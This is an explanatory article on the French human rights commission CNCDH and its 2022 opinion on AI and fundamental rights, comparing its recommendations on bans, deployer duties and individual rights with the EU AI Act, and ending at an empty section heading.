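# France's national human rights commission (CNCDH) and its 2022 opinion on AI and fundamental rights

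## The commission and how it came to examine AI

The Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH) is France's national human rights institution. It advises the government and parliament, but its advice is not binding. On 7 April 2022 its plenary assembly unanimously adopted an opinion (*avis*) on artificial intelligence with 19 recommendations, while the European Union was still negotiating the AI Act, its general law on the technology. The *Opinion on the impact of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights* called for bans on certain uses of AI, duties for organisations that use AI systems, and rights for the people those systems affect.

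### An adviser on human rights

The French foreign ministry created the commission by an order of 17 March 1947, with ten members and the jurist René Cassin as chair, according to ACAT-France, a Christian human rights association. Its original name was much longer and mentioned the codification of international law as well as human rights, according to *CNCDH, Défenseur des droits, des institutions indispensables* (2018), by the human rights league LDH. In June 1947 Cassin prepared a 45-article draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in Paris in 1948. The commission became the CNCDH in 1989.

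A law of 5 March 2007 now establishes its independence and defines its job as giving advice and making proposals. The commission's internal rules, the *Règlement intérieur* (2026), set out how it produces opinions. The government or parliament can request one. The commission's president can also propose a subject that neither has raised, either on their own initiative or at the request of members. Two internal committees then rule on the proposal, and if either refuses, the next plenary assembly decides. The commission sends each finished opinion to the prime minister, the ministers concerned and the presidents of both chambers of parliament, and publishes it in the *Journal officiel*, the state gazette. Ministers do not have to follow it. The commission can also submit observations to French courts, but it does not decide cases.

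The CNCDH has 64 members: 30 experts, 30 representatives of associations and trade unions, and four who sit because of another office they hold. According to its *Appel à candidature* (2026), a call for new members, the heads of the Council of State, the Court of Cassation and the Court of Auditors supervise the selection of the experts and representatives, and the prime minister then appoints them. Members are unpaid.

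There is some dispute over how independent the commission is. In 2022 it held "A" accreditation from the United Nations, the grade for institutions that fully meet the Paris Principles, the UN's 1993 standards for national human rights bodies, and the CNCDH (2026) still describes itself as accredited. *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés*, a legal survey of the year 2025, places the commission among the bodies that call themselves independent but are not on France's statutory list of independent authorities. In a June 2026 op-ed in Le Monde, *Lorsque les contre-pouvoirs dépendent, dans leur désignation, de l'autorité* (2026), a group of unions and the LDH named the CNCDH among the institutions whose appointments give the executive too much influence. The criticism has some merit, because the prime minister signs the appointments of people whose task is to criticise the government.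 But the three senior judges must give their view of the candidates, and the government must publish it.

Jean-Marie Burguburu, a Paris lawyer, was president when the commission adopted the AI opinion. He had held the post since 2020, according to the CNCDH's *Rapport mandature 2019-2022* (2022), which he signed, and the CNCDH (2022) announced his second term in November 2022. The programme of the CNCDH's *Assises des droits de l'homme* (2025) lists him as opening the conference on 4 November 2025 as president. The terms of the appointed members ended on 11 November 2026. A president's term can be renewed only once, so someone else has to succeed Burguburu.

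The CNCDH refers individual complaints, such as one from a person whom an algorithm has wrongly flagged for benefit fraud, to other bodies. One is the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman, whose work includes discrimination complaints. That office has a firmer legal basis than the CNCDH in Article 71-1 of the Constitution, under which the appointment examined by deputies was made (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 85*, 2026). François-Noël Buffet has held the office since 23 July 2026, for a six-year term that cannot be renewed or revoked (Défenseur des droits, 2026). The CNIL, the data protection authority, supervises the handling of personal data and can inspect organisations and fine them. The CNCDH has none of these powers, but it can comment on a law before it is adopted, across the whole range of human rights.

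### From drones and online hate to a general opinion

The CNIL and the Defender of Rights both examined algorithms before the commission did. In 2017 the CNIL published a general report on the ethics of algorithms after a wide public consultation. That year the Defender of Rights also warned that software for detecting social security fraud could discriminate, because it singled out categories of people for checks.

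The commission came to examine AI through two French debates, one on policing and one on online hate. On 26 November 2020 it adopted an opinion on the global security bill, a policing bill that covered the use of drones. It warned that drones with facial recognition software could have a "chilling effect", because people who expect to be recognised may stay away from demonstrations they have a right to attend. On 8 July 2021, in an opinion on online hate, it examined the algorithms that social networks use to moderate posts and to choose what each user sees. It argued that freedom of conscience requires people to have more control over what a platform shows them, and so proposed a right to configure the feed, which would let users set the criteria by which a network selects and presents content. The commission returned to both concerns in its 2022 opinion, when it addressed biometric surveillance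 and individual rights.

By then the CNCDH could respond to the draft AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses: systems likely to cause harm by manipulating people subliminally or exploiting the vulnerabilities of groups such as children; social scoring by or for public authorities; and, with exceptions, real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement. An annex listed "high-risk" uses in areas such as education, employment, social benefits, policing, justice and migration. The European Commission could add to that list through a procedure that might take six months. High-risk systems had to meet requirements on risk management, data and monitoring, but most of this work fell to providers, the companies that develop the systems. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems (the draft called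 them "users"), had few obligations. Lighter disclosure rules covered chatbots, emotion recognition and deepfakes.

The commission took up the subject on its own initiative (*s'est auto-saisie*), according to its *Avis relatif à l'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur les droits fondamentaux* (2022). It addressed its recommendations to France so that the country would work for an ambitious legal framework, according to its press release, *Intelligence artificielle et droits humains* (2022). The timing was good because France held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2022, and so chaired the member states' negotiations on the draft AI Act.

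The commission heard 36 people. Nearly half were academics, mostly lawyers and computer scientists. Others came from the CNIL, the Defender of Rights, the UN human rights office and La Quadrature du Net, an association that campaigns against digital surveillance. Numeum, the trade body of French digital companies, sent four people, and the CGT trade union sent three. The commission also heard an officer who coordinates AI work at the gendarmerie, the military police force, and a representative of ATD Fourth World, an anti-poverty movement. It also heard the government's coordinator for AI strategy and Cédric Villani, the mathematician and member of parliament whose 2018 report had shaped that strategy.

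The list includes no benefits agency, although social security algorithms are among the opinion's recurring examples. It also includes no individual company that builds AI systems, and the commission heard the industry only through its trade body. These gaps may be one reason the opinion is stronger on principles than on what a given duty would cost an organisation or how its staff would carry it out.

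### Why existing rules seemed insufficient

The commission's case for new law starts from the rules that already existed in 2022. These included many ethical commitments, such as the practical guide to "ethical AI" that Numeum launched in September 2021 and the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO adopted that November. The CNCDH objected that such commitments depend on the good will of companies and impose no obligations on states. It did not object to their content, which largely overlaps with human rights, including dignity, autonomy and non-discrimination. It accepted labels and certificates as a supplement to binding rules, provided that a regulator supervises them.

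Binding law also applied to AI, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and anti-discrimination law. The commission objected that their coverage was incomplete. Many AI systems use data that identify nobody, and they can affect rights other than privacy and equality. They can also disadvantage groups that discrimination law does not recognise. The commission took an example from the CNIL's 2017 report, in which an algorithm finds correlations and uses them to define a group, such as dog owners in the Paris region, aged 35 to 40, who do sport at least twice a week. A health insurer might then charge members of this group a different price.

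The example shows a gap in discrimination law, since owning a dog is not a protected characteristic. It is a weaker example of a gap in the GDPR. Forming the group from anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but an insurer that applies the resulting price to a named customer is processing that customer's personal data, so the GDPR applies again. The gap is therefore real but narrower than the opinion's wording suggests. A better example would be a crime forecast based on neighbourhood statistics that leads police to send more patrols to certain streets, which can change residents' lives even though the data contains no names.

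### Recommendations 1 to 3

In its first recommendation, the commission asked public institutions to prefer a more neutral term than "artificial intelligence", such as "Algorithmic Decision Support System". It argued that "artificial intelligence", "neural networks" and "deep learning" describe software as if it were a person, when it is above all mathematics, and that such words make some people needlessly hostile to the systems and others far too trusting. The rest of the opinion still uses "AI", for convenience and because the term is widely used.

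The proposed term is an improvement for the systems that worried the commission most, those that score benefit claimants or sort job applications, because it names their function. It does not suit software that generates text and images, since a program that drafts a letter or produces a picture is not supporting a decision in any ordinary sense. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight months after the opinion, but the term already fit poorly when the opinion was published. The opinion itself deals with chatbots and deepfakes, and the draft AI Act defined AI systems by their outputs, which included "content" as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions.

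The word "support" is more awkward because it implies that a human decides. Yet the commission acknowledged that some systems decide alone, and it discussed at length its concern about automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when they are meant to check it. An office whose staff approve whatever the software proposes could truthfully say that it uses a decision support system, which would hide the problem. The commission has had difficulty with the term too. Its declaration of 10 November 2026 is about "autonomous weapons systems", the usual expression in arms control and one very different from "decision support".

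In Recommendation 2, the commission called for binding law at two levels. In the EU, it wanted stronger provisions in the draft AI Act to guarantee fundamental rights. An EU regulation is binding anyway, so this demand was about content. The commission regarded the draft as a necessary step but thought it had too few guarantees. The commission also wanted a treaty from the Council of Europe, the Strasbourg human rights organisation, which is separate from the EU and has more members. It called this treaty a "Convention 108+ on AI". The model was Convention 108 of 1981, the first binding international agreement on data protection, which the Council of Europe modernised in 2018 as "Convention 108+". A Council of Europe committee had already published possible elements of an AI treaty in December 2021, and a successor committee was about to negotiate the text.

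The Council of Europe adopted the treaty in May 2024 under another name, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, and opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe, and it binds only those that ratify it.

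The AI convention is the kind of binding international instrument on AI and human rights that the commission had asked for, but it is weaker in substance than its model, Convention 108+, which applies to both the public and the private sector. The AI convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party can choose between applying the convention's obligations and addressing the risks by other measures. States can also exempt activities that protect national security. The commission had criticised ethics charters for leaving companies to their own good will, so from its point of view the choice over the private sector is a considerable concession.

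In Recommendation 3, the commission calls for a "human rights-based approach" in the reforms then under way, a phrase from an opinion it had adopted in July 2018. Under this approach, the people a policy affects should be able to define their own needs, and the most marginalised should take part in both the debate about AI systems and their supervision. The recommendation is hard to apply because it names no procedure or particular reform, and a government could claim to have followed it whatever it did. It matters mainly as the premise for the more concrete proposals in the 2022 opinion, above all the demand that organisations consult the people affected before deciding whether to use an AI system.

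## The uses of AI the commission wanted banned

Recommendations 4 to 8 are in the opinion's section on "red lines", the uses of AI that the commission thought too harmful for the state to permit. They deal with manipulative interfaces, social scoring, remote biometric identification, AI in court and emotion recognition.

### The test for a ban

The commission agreed that the EU should ban some uses of AI, but it objected that the draft AI Act barely explained how the European Commission had chosen them. It proposed using the "triple test" from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which France's Constitutional Council and Council of State also apply. Under this test, an AI system may interfere with a freedom only if the interference is appropriate, meaning it serves a legitimate aim; necessary, meaning it goes no further than that aim requires and no less harmful means would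 work; and proportionate, meaning the burden on people is not excessive for the result. For example, a school that scans pupils' faces at the gate would probably fail on necessity, because it could use badges instead.

The commission did not apply the test to each use in turn. It said it had chosen a general approach and might examine particular applications in later opinions. The test is also better suited to judging a specific use in its circumstances than to drawing up bans, which apply whatever the circumstances. The test most influenced the exceptions the commission was willing to accept, above all for biometric identification.

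The bans the EU eventually adopted are in Article 5 of the AI Act. They have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. By early 2026 no authority had announced any enforcement. The Act does not cover systems that states use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes.

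Article 5 of the final law contains more bans than the draft did. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), an academic chapter, credits the European data protection authorities and campaign groups such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights. Many bodies were therefore asking for similar changes, so a match between the commission's opinion and the final law does not show that the commission influenced the law.

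The AI Act also bans some uses that the commission's recommendations did not cover. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, includes bans on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, and on using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added bans on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

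### Manipulative interfaces

The draft AI Act banned systems that subliminally manipulated people or exploited vulnerabilities, such as those due to age or disability, but only if the systems distorted people's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The commission thought words such as "subliminal" and "substantial" made it hard to tell what the ban covered.

The commission's examples were "nudges" and "sludges", two common techniques in online design. A nudge steers users towards a choice, as when a shop labels a product "popular". A sludge discourages a choice by making it tedious, as when a website offers one button to accept all cookies and a long menu to refuse them. Both exploit cognitive biases, but users can see the label and the button, so neither is subliminal in the ordinary sense. The commission was also concerned about "augmented dark patterns", interfaces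 that use algorithms to adapt to each user's reactions and exploit that user's weaknesses.

In Recommendation 4, the CNCDH called for a ban on interfaces that exploit users' weaknesses to manipulate them to their "detriment", whether or not the manipulation is intended. The ban would apply even if users could perceive the technique.

The final law partly does the same. Article 5 now covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones, and it applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect. The list of vulnerabilities now includes a person's social or economic situation, which could matter for someone in debt who is offered expensive credit. But the technique must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", a higher threshold than the commission's "detriment" and one that a misleading cookie menu would rarely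 meet.

Such a menu may not involve AI, so the AI Act was the wrong law for much of what the commission wanted. The commission also supported members of the European Parliament who were trying to ban manipulative techniques on very large platforms through the Digital Services Act. That law, which the EU adopted in October 2022, bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, with or without AI.

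### Social scoring

Social scoring means rating people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and treating them worse because of the result. The draft banned it only when public authorities did it or had it done for them. The commission objected that private companies, such as social networks, also hold large amounts of personal data and can score people too. In Recommendation 5 it sided with the European data protection authorities and asked for a ban on any type of social scoring, whether by public authorities or companies.

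The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had already extended the ban on social scoring to private actors in a compromise text of November 2021, five months before the opinion. The final Article 5 applies regardless of who does the scoring.

The EU's AI Act bans social scoring only if the rating covers a period of time and the score leads to bad treatment that is either in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of a score derived from the tenant's social media posts could fall under the ban. A bank that refuses a loan because the applicant failed to repay earlier ones normally would not, although the Act classes this kind of credit scoring as high-risk. The commission's wording, "any type of social scoring", had no such limits and, taken literally, might have covered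 ordinary credit checks. The final text is therefore narrower than the recommendation but easier to apply.

### Remote biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance by their face, voice, gait or similar traits. The draft AI Act banned only its real-time use by law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. Police could use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety; and to find or identify people suspected of certain crimes.

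The CNCDH started from the chilling effect it had warned about in its 2020 opinion on drones, a risk the European Commission had also acknowledged. It argued that identification from recordings deters people just as much, yet the draft permitted it as a high-risk use. The CNCDH did not explain why the effect is the same, but a reason is easy to see. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration cares whether the police will find out, and it matters little whether that happens the same afternoon or a month later. Real-time identification does have its own danger, because officers can act on it immediately, for instance by stopping a known activist on the way to a march. The CNCDH cited no study of how people behave under either kind of surveillance, so its claim that both deter people equally is plausible but unproven.

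The commission also objected to the ban because it read it as covering the pursuit of offenders but not the use of the technology to prevent public disorder, where it thought the risk to freedoms was at least as great. This objection is weaker, because the draft AI Act defined "law enforcement" to include preventing crimes and threats to public security. A larger gap was that the ban did not apply to private operators, such as a shopping centre that scans its visitors' faces. Data protection law restricts that use, but Recommendation 6 would have banned it, since it does not distinguish between the police and other users.

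The exception for suspects worried the commission most. The draft defined the crimes using the European arrest warrant list, which has more than thirty entries. They include arms trafficking and armed robbery, but also fraud, forging administrative documents and trafficking in stolen vehicles. The commission argued that an exception covering so many crimes undermined the ban.

In Recommendation 6, the commission called for a ban on all remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, whether in real time or later, except to prevent a serious and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety or to facilities of vital importance. This is inconsistent with paragraph 24 of the opinion, where the commission also accepted targeted searches for potential victims of crime, under strict supervision. Police looking for an abducted child could probably rely on the imminent threat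 to the child's life, but paragraph 24 would also let them search for a trafficking victim whose life is not in immediate danger, which Recommendation 6 would prohibit. The recommendation is more permissive than the draft in one respect, because the draft had no separate exception for vital facilities.

#### The case for the exceptions

The case for letting police use this technology rests on speed and the number of cameras. According to the CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), France has an estimated 90,000 public security cameras, and it is generally agreed that staff cannot watch all the images. Supporters of algorithmic video surveillance, software that flags preset events without identifying anyone, argue that it makes up for this shortage of staff attention. The argument is at least as strong for finding one person. Officers cannot compare a missing child's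 photograph with every face on hundreds of screens, and by the time they have reviewed the recordings the child may be far away. The AI Act reflects this concern by requiring authorities to consider how serious, likely and extensive the harm would be if they did not use the system.

The main objection is that facial recognition software must scan everyone who passes to find one person. It can also identify the wrong person, which can lead to the arrest of someone innocent. The CNCDH pointed to studies in which facial recognition worked best on white men, who are overrepresented in the training images, and made more errors with people of African descent, especially women. More varied training images might reduce the problem, but companies have been tempted to take photographs from social networks without permission to get them.

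The commission had conceded much of the police's case by accepting exceptions for victims and imminent threats. The remaining dispute was over the search for suspects. The exception for imminent threats already covers a suspect who is about to hurt someone. Police usually have more time and other means to find other suspects, so it is harder to show that scanning a crowd is necessary. Police could reply that some dangerous suspects never reveal when they will strike, and that a fugitive may pass a camera only once. The second point is a good reason for an exception covering a few very serious crimes, but a weak one for an exception that includes forgery.

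#### What the final law allows

The AI Act kept all three exceptions for real-time identification but narrowed the one for suspects. Annex II lists 16 types of crime, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery and environmental crime. Fraud, corruption, forgery and trafficking in stolen vehicles are no longer on the list. Article 26(10), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, sets much looser rules for identification from recordings.

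| | Real time | From recordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or safety, or a terrorist attack; finding suspects | Any police purpose with a link to a crime, criminal proceedings, a threat of a crime or a specific missing person |
| Crimes (for suspects) | 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any |
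| Authorisation | From a judge or independent authority before use; in urgent cases police must apply within 24 hours | From a judge or administrative authority, before use or within 48 hours; none for the first identification of a potential suspect |
| National law | A state must pass one before its police can use the technology | The Act does not require one, but states can be stricter |
| Start date | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

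Police who want to use real-time identification must also assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, though in urgent cases they can register it afterwards. They may use it only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. If the judge or authority refuses permission, they must stop at once and delete the data. Neither form of identification can be the sole basis for a decision that has adverse legal consequences for someone.

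The Act does not require police to ask a judge before using recorded footage to make a first identification of a suspect. If a camera films someone breaking a window during a demonstration, they can run the face through a database to obtain a name. They could not lawfully identify every marcher in the same footage, because the Act forbids untargeted use with no link to a crime. This protects peaceful demonstrators on paper, but it does less to reduce the chilling effect the commission described, since demonstrators cannot see which faces the police search for afterwards.

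The July 2026 amendments weakened the protection further by postponing the duties for this type of high-risk system to December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly before that. Until the new rules apply, police remain subject to EU and national data protection law.

In June 2024, a month after EU governments gave the AI Act final approval, the commission said in paragraph 33 of its opinion on surveillance of public space that the Act had softened some of the exceptions for real-time identification but still left wide scope for using it. That fairly describes the list of crimes, but it gives little weight to the new safeguards, especially the rule that a state must first pass its own law.

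The commission then said it was renewing its 2022 recommendation. In paragraph 33 it again called for a ban on remote biometric identification that was not limited to real-time use. It described a threat to life, safety or vital facilities as the "only" exception, so the reasoning no longer included the search for victims either. Yet Recommendation 4, in the list at the end of the 2024 opinion, covers only real-time identification. The CNCDH did not explain the difference, which may be a drafting error. If the commission meant to narrow its demand, it dropped its objection to identification after the fact, the form that the AI Act controls least.

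### AI in court

The commission was concerned about two kinds of AI in court, software that predicts how a person will behave and software that helps judges with other tasks. Its main example of the first was COMPAS, a program that several US states use to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime. Private companies design such tools and can keep the source code secret, so neither the judge nor the parties can fully understand how the software reached its result. The draft AI Act classed police tools for predicting offending and reoffending as high-risk but did not ban them, as Ni Loideain (2021) noted.

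The commission cited *State v. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in July 2016. Eric Loomis argued that his sentence was unfair because the judge had considered a COMPAS score that he could not properly challenge. The court upheld the sentence, ruling that judges may consider such scores if they come with written warnings about their limits, but may not let them determine the sentence. The case illustrates the secrecy that concerned the commission, but the court did not find that this secrecy threatened the rights of the defence.

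Article 47 of France's data protection law, as amended in December 2018, already prohibited courts from using automated processing intended to assess aspects of a person's personality as the basis for any decision that involves assessing that person's behaviour. This is stricter than the GDPR, which only restricts decisions based *exclusively* on automated processing.

French law still allows software for other judicial tasks, such as calculating compensation. The justice ministry developed DataJust, an experimental program for assessing compensation for physical injuries, but abandoned it in January 2022. According to the CNCDH, the ministry found that there were too many criteria to consider and that studying and preventing bias would take too many resources. The commission accepted that judges could have a digital tool for this purpose, but not one based on machine learning, which it considered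 too opaque for people who are entitled to an explanation. It also doubted that training judges or making the software easier to understand would be enough. Overworked judges might adopt its results almost automatically, and people in court might doubt the impartiality of a judge who relies on a machine.

Recommendation 7 is surprisingly mild after these warnings. In it, the commission calls only for further reflection on the benefits and limits of AI in judicial proceedings. This is probably because French law already prohibited the most dangerous use, and the others varied too much for a single ban. For example, the commission thought that software for searching past judgments, which often relies on machine learning, could be useful to lawyers. The commission also planned further work on AI and justice. But it had reached a firm view on machine learning in compensation cases and could have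 included it in the recommendation.

Article 5 now bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective facts. A tool like COMPAS, which also uses a person's criminal record, could fall outside the ban because of the word "solely". The stricter national rule still applies to French courts.

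### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software is meant to infer what people feel from their face, voice or body. The draft AI Act required its users to inform the people exposed to it, and classed it as high-risk when police used it. The commission wanted it banned, and was particularly concerned about its use to select people. The commission relied on a Council of Europe committee's finding that no solid scientific evidence supports reading emotions from a face, but thought that the practice could be inappropriate even if the software worked.

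Recommendation 8 called for a general ban on emotion recognition, with an exception for uses that strengthen people's autonomy or make their fundamental rights more effective. The commission had in mind learning activities for people with disabilities and companion robots for the elderly. It admitted that the technology was imprecise, which creates some tension with the exception, because software that cannot read a job applicant's face reliably will not read a disabled pupil's face reliably either. The exception makes sense only if mistakes do little harm. A misread expression may waste a few minutes of a learning exercise, but in a job interview it can lose someone the job. The exception is also vague, since a company could claim that almost any product promotes autonomy.

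The final Act reverses the CNCDH's approach, allowing emotion recognition by default and banning it only at work and in education. Even there, the Act permits it for medical or safety reasons, such as monitoring how tired a pilot is, an example the European Commission gives. The ban is clearer than the CNCDH's proposal and protects employees and pupils, who can rarely refuse. An employer may not, for example, use software to judge whether staff are bored in a meeting. But the ban leaves out other people who cannot easily refuse, such as suspects, whose emotions police may use software to gauge during questioning, subject to the rules for high-risk systems.

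## Duties for organisations that use AI and rights for the people affected

Most uses of AI are not harmful enough to ban, and the longer part of the commission's opinion covers them. Recommendations 9 to 14 deal mainly with organisations that use AI, and Recommendations 15 to 19 with the people affected.

### The objection to a central list

The CNCDH gave three reasons why the draft AI Act's list of high-risk uses, fixed in advance for the whole EU, would not protect people well enough.

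One reason was that new uses of AI appear faster than EU institutions can amend a list. The draft, for example, had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and the negotiators had to add them later.

The commission also argued that machine learning systems can develop in ways their designers never intended, so some risks appear only once a system is in use. Its example was a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users steered into posting racist comments soon after its launch in 2016. The example is weak because the case is unusual. A program that scores benefit claimants, for instance, normally stays the same until someone retrains it. The commission's conclusion still holds, because an office may apply such a program to a different population, or its staff may trust it too much, and the provider cannot foresee either problem.

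The commission's main reason was that the draft placed most duties on providers. A software company can test a recruitment program for errors, but the employer decides which jobs to use it for, which score leads to rejection and whether anyone reads the rejected applications. The GDPR already required organisations to assess the impact of data processing on people's rights and freedoms, but only when the processing involves personal data and is likely to create a high risk.

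### Assessment, consultation and oversight

In Recommendation 9, the commission called on every deployer, public or private, to assess an AI system's impact on fundamental rights. A deployer that finds risks should also estimate how likely and how serious they are. The assessment has at least four parts:

1. the purpose of the system;
2. the fundamental rights it may affect;
3. a review of whether the system is necessary, suits its purpose and is proportionate to the harm it may do;
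4. the deployer's plans for monitoring the system and reducing the risks.

The review in part 3 uses the same test as the commission's discussion of bans and requires deployers to explain what AI would add to their existing way of working. The commission counted environmental damage among the harms to weigh and wanted deployers to justify the settings they choose. Its examples included tax fraud detection, personnel management and software that directs warehouse workers by voice.

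Under Recommendation 10, an organisation would consult people before deciding whether to use an AI system. The commission suggested three levels of risk.

| Risk | Systems | Consultation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | Any that affect people's rights | All stakeholders, including staff representatives and associations of consumers, service users and disadvantaged people |
| Moderate | Those that do not affect rights directly, such as software for managing staff leave | Optional, but affected persons or their representatives can request it |
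| Low | Not defined | None, but affected persons or their representatives can ask for the assessment |

This scheme has two flaws. The high level covers anything that affects people's rights, so the deployer's estimate of the risk's likelihood and seriousness hardly matters. A system that might delay a small payment by a day would need as much consultation as one that could leave a family without income. The deployer also chooses the level itself, so an organisation that would rather not consult anyone has a reason to play down the risk.

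Under Recommendation 11, deployers should monitor the system for as long as they use it. If the assessment found a significant risk, staff and affected persons should take part in regular tests and surveys. Otherwise the deployer can do the monitoring alone. In companies, the commission wanted to involve the social and economic committee, the elected body that represents employees. French labour law already requires companies with at least 50 employees to consult this committee when they introduce new technology, so the larger change would be for people outside the organisation, such as claimants and customers.

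The commission was especially concerned about discrimination. Software that learns from a company's past hiring can reproduce the prejudices of past recruiters. It can also use one fact as a proxy for another, such as diet for religion. A rejected applicant sees only one decision, which is not enough to reveal a pattern that becomes visible across hundreds. The Defender of Rights and the CNIL had already recommended monitoring algorithms after their introduction, as health authorities monitor the side effects of medicines.

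People need some knowledge of AI to take part in any of this, so Recommendations 12 to 14 call for public money for training materials, national debates modelled on France's public consultations on bioethics, and more teaching about AI in schools. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, French education law now provides for pupils to receive a certificate of awareness about digital tools and AI.

### Rights over individual decisions

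The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. The commission objected that this restriction does not cover anonymised data and that member states can authorise exceptions if they provide safeguards. The word "solely" also limits the rule, since a decision may fall outside it if an official merely confirms the software's result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in the SCHUFA case in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

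In Recommendation 15, the CNCDH asked for a human to check individual decisions, with the form of the check depending on the risk. One person or a panel might do the check, before the decision or afterwards on request. To counter automation bias, the commission wanted staff to know what data the system uses, how it weighs criteria and how reliable it is, and to be trained in its limits. It also wanted staff to be free to depart from the system's recommendation without extra formalities.

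The rule on formalities is the most practical of these measures. If caseworkers must write a justification to disagree with the software but only have to click to agree, busy ones will usually agree. But without written reasons, nobody can check later whether staff overrule the software fairly. Requiring a short reason in both cases would solve this. The commission's confidence in training is harder to understand, because it had doubted that training would stop overworked judges from adopting a machine's results, and benefit caseworkers are about as busy.

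In the same recommendation, the commission also asks public services to keep a human agent available to anyone who needs one. It took this from the Defender of Rights, who had warned that people struggle to assert their rights as these services move online.

Recommendation 16 extends the right to configure a social media feed, which the commission had proposed in 2021, to chatbots and other systems that interact with people. It says that "users" should have this right. The opinion elsewhere uses that word for deployers, but the surrounding paragraphs make clear that here it means people using the service. The AI Act contains no such right. The Digital Services Act comes closer by requiring very large platforms to offer at least one way of ranking content that does not rely on profiling the user. This lets people refuse ranking based on profiling, but not set their own criteria.

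In Recommendation 17, the commission called for companies and public authorities to tell people, without exception, when they have used an algorithm to make an individual decision about them. French law already required public authorities to do this, but with many exceptions, including national defence, public security and the prevention of offences. The commission objected that these exceptions came from rules on access to administrative documents. It argued that a good reason for keeping an algorithm's workings secret does not justify hiding its use. This is convincing for decisions that people might challenge in court, but less so for covert police work, where telling a suspect about the software would also reveal the investigation.

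In Recommendation 18, the commission called for a right to have a human review any decision that has significant consequences for a person and relies even partly on an algorithm. The reviewer must be able to examine the person's file.

On request, French authorities already had to explain in intelligible terms how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used and where they came from, how it weighted the criteria in that person's case, and what operations it carried out. Companies had no equivalent duty under these rules. The commission thought that banks, insurers and social networks could explain their main criteria without publishing source code, so trade secrets need not be an obstacle. Yet in Recommendation 19 it recommended only "thinking about" extending the duty to them, which is too cautious given its own argument.

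### An illustration: choosing households for fraud checks

In this fictional example, a benefit office pays 100,000 households and can check 2,000 of them a year for fraud and overpayment. It is considering software that would score each household, so that staff could check the 2,000 with the highest scores. The steps in the example follow the commission's recommendations.

The office begins with the assessment. The software is meant to find overpayments that the office misses when it chooses files at random. It may affect claimants' privacy, access to benefits and right to non-discrimination. To show that the software is necessary, the office has to ask whether a simpler method, such as comparing declared incomes with tax records, would work as well. To judge proportionality, it has to weigh the money it would recover against weeks of letters and perhaps suspended payments for families who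 did nothing wrong. It also plans how to monitor the results.

The risk is high because the score affects people's rights. Before signing a contract, the office consults its staff representatives, claimants' associations and an anti-poverty group. One association points out that the software treats frequent changes of address as a warning sign, and that women who have left violent partners often move. The office could remove that criterion or abandon the purchase, but the commission's procedure would not force it to do either.

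After a year, the office reviews the checks. Lone parents head 15,000 of the 100,000 households but 800 of the 2,000 that staff checked. Staff therefore checked 5.3% of lone-parent households and 1.4% of the others, an almost fourfold difference. No lone parent could have discovered this from her own letter. The figures do not prove that the score is unfair, because lone parents may really receive more overpayments, for instance if their incomes change more often. To test this, the office could also check several hundred households at random and compare the error rates. The commission asked for tests of this general kind but did not specify any.

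A mother learns by letter that an algorithm selected her household for a fraud check. A caseworker sees that her score rose because she changed jobs twice, and closes the check without having to justify the decision on a special form. If the benefits office cuts her benefit instead, she can speak to a human agent, ask for an explanation and have someone review her file. She has no right to configure the score, and it would make no sense for claimants to set the criteria for their own fraud checks. Under French law as it stood in 2022, the office might not have told her about the algorithm, because preventing offences was one of the exceptions to the duty to disclose its use.

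### The 2023 joint call and its critics

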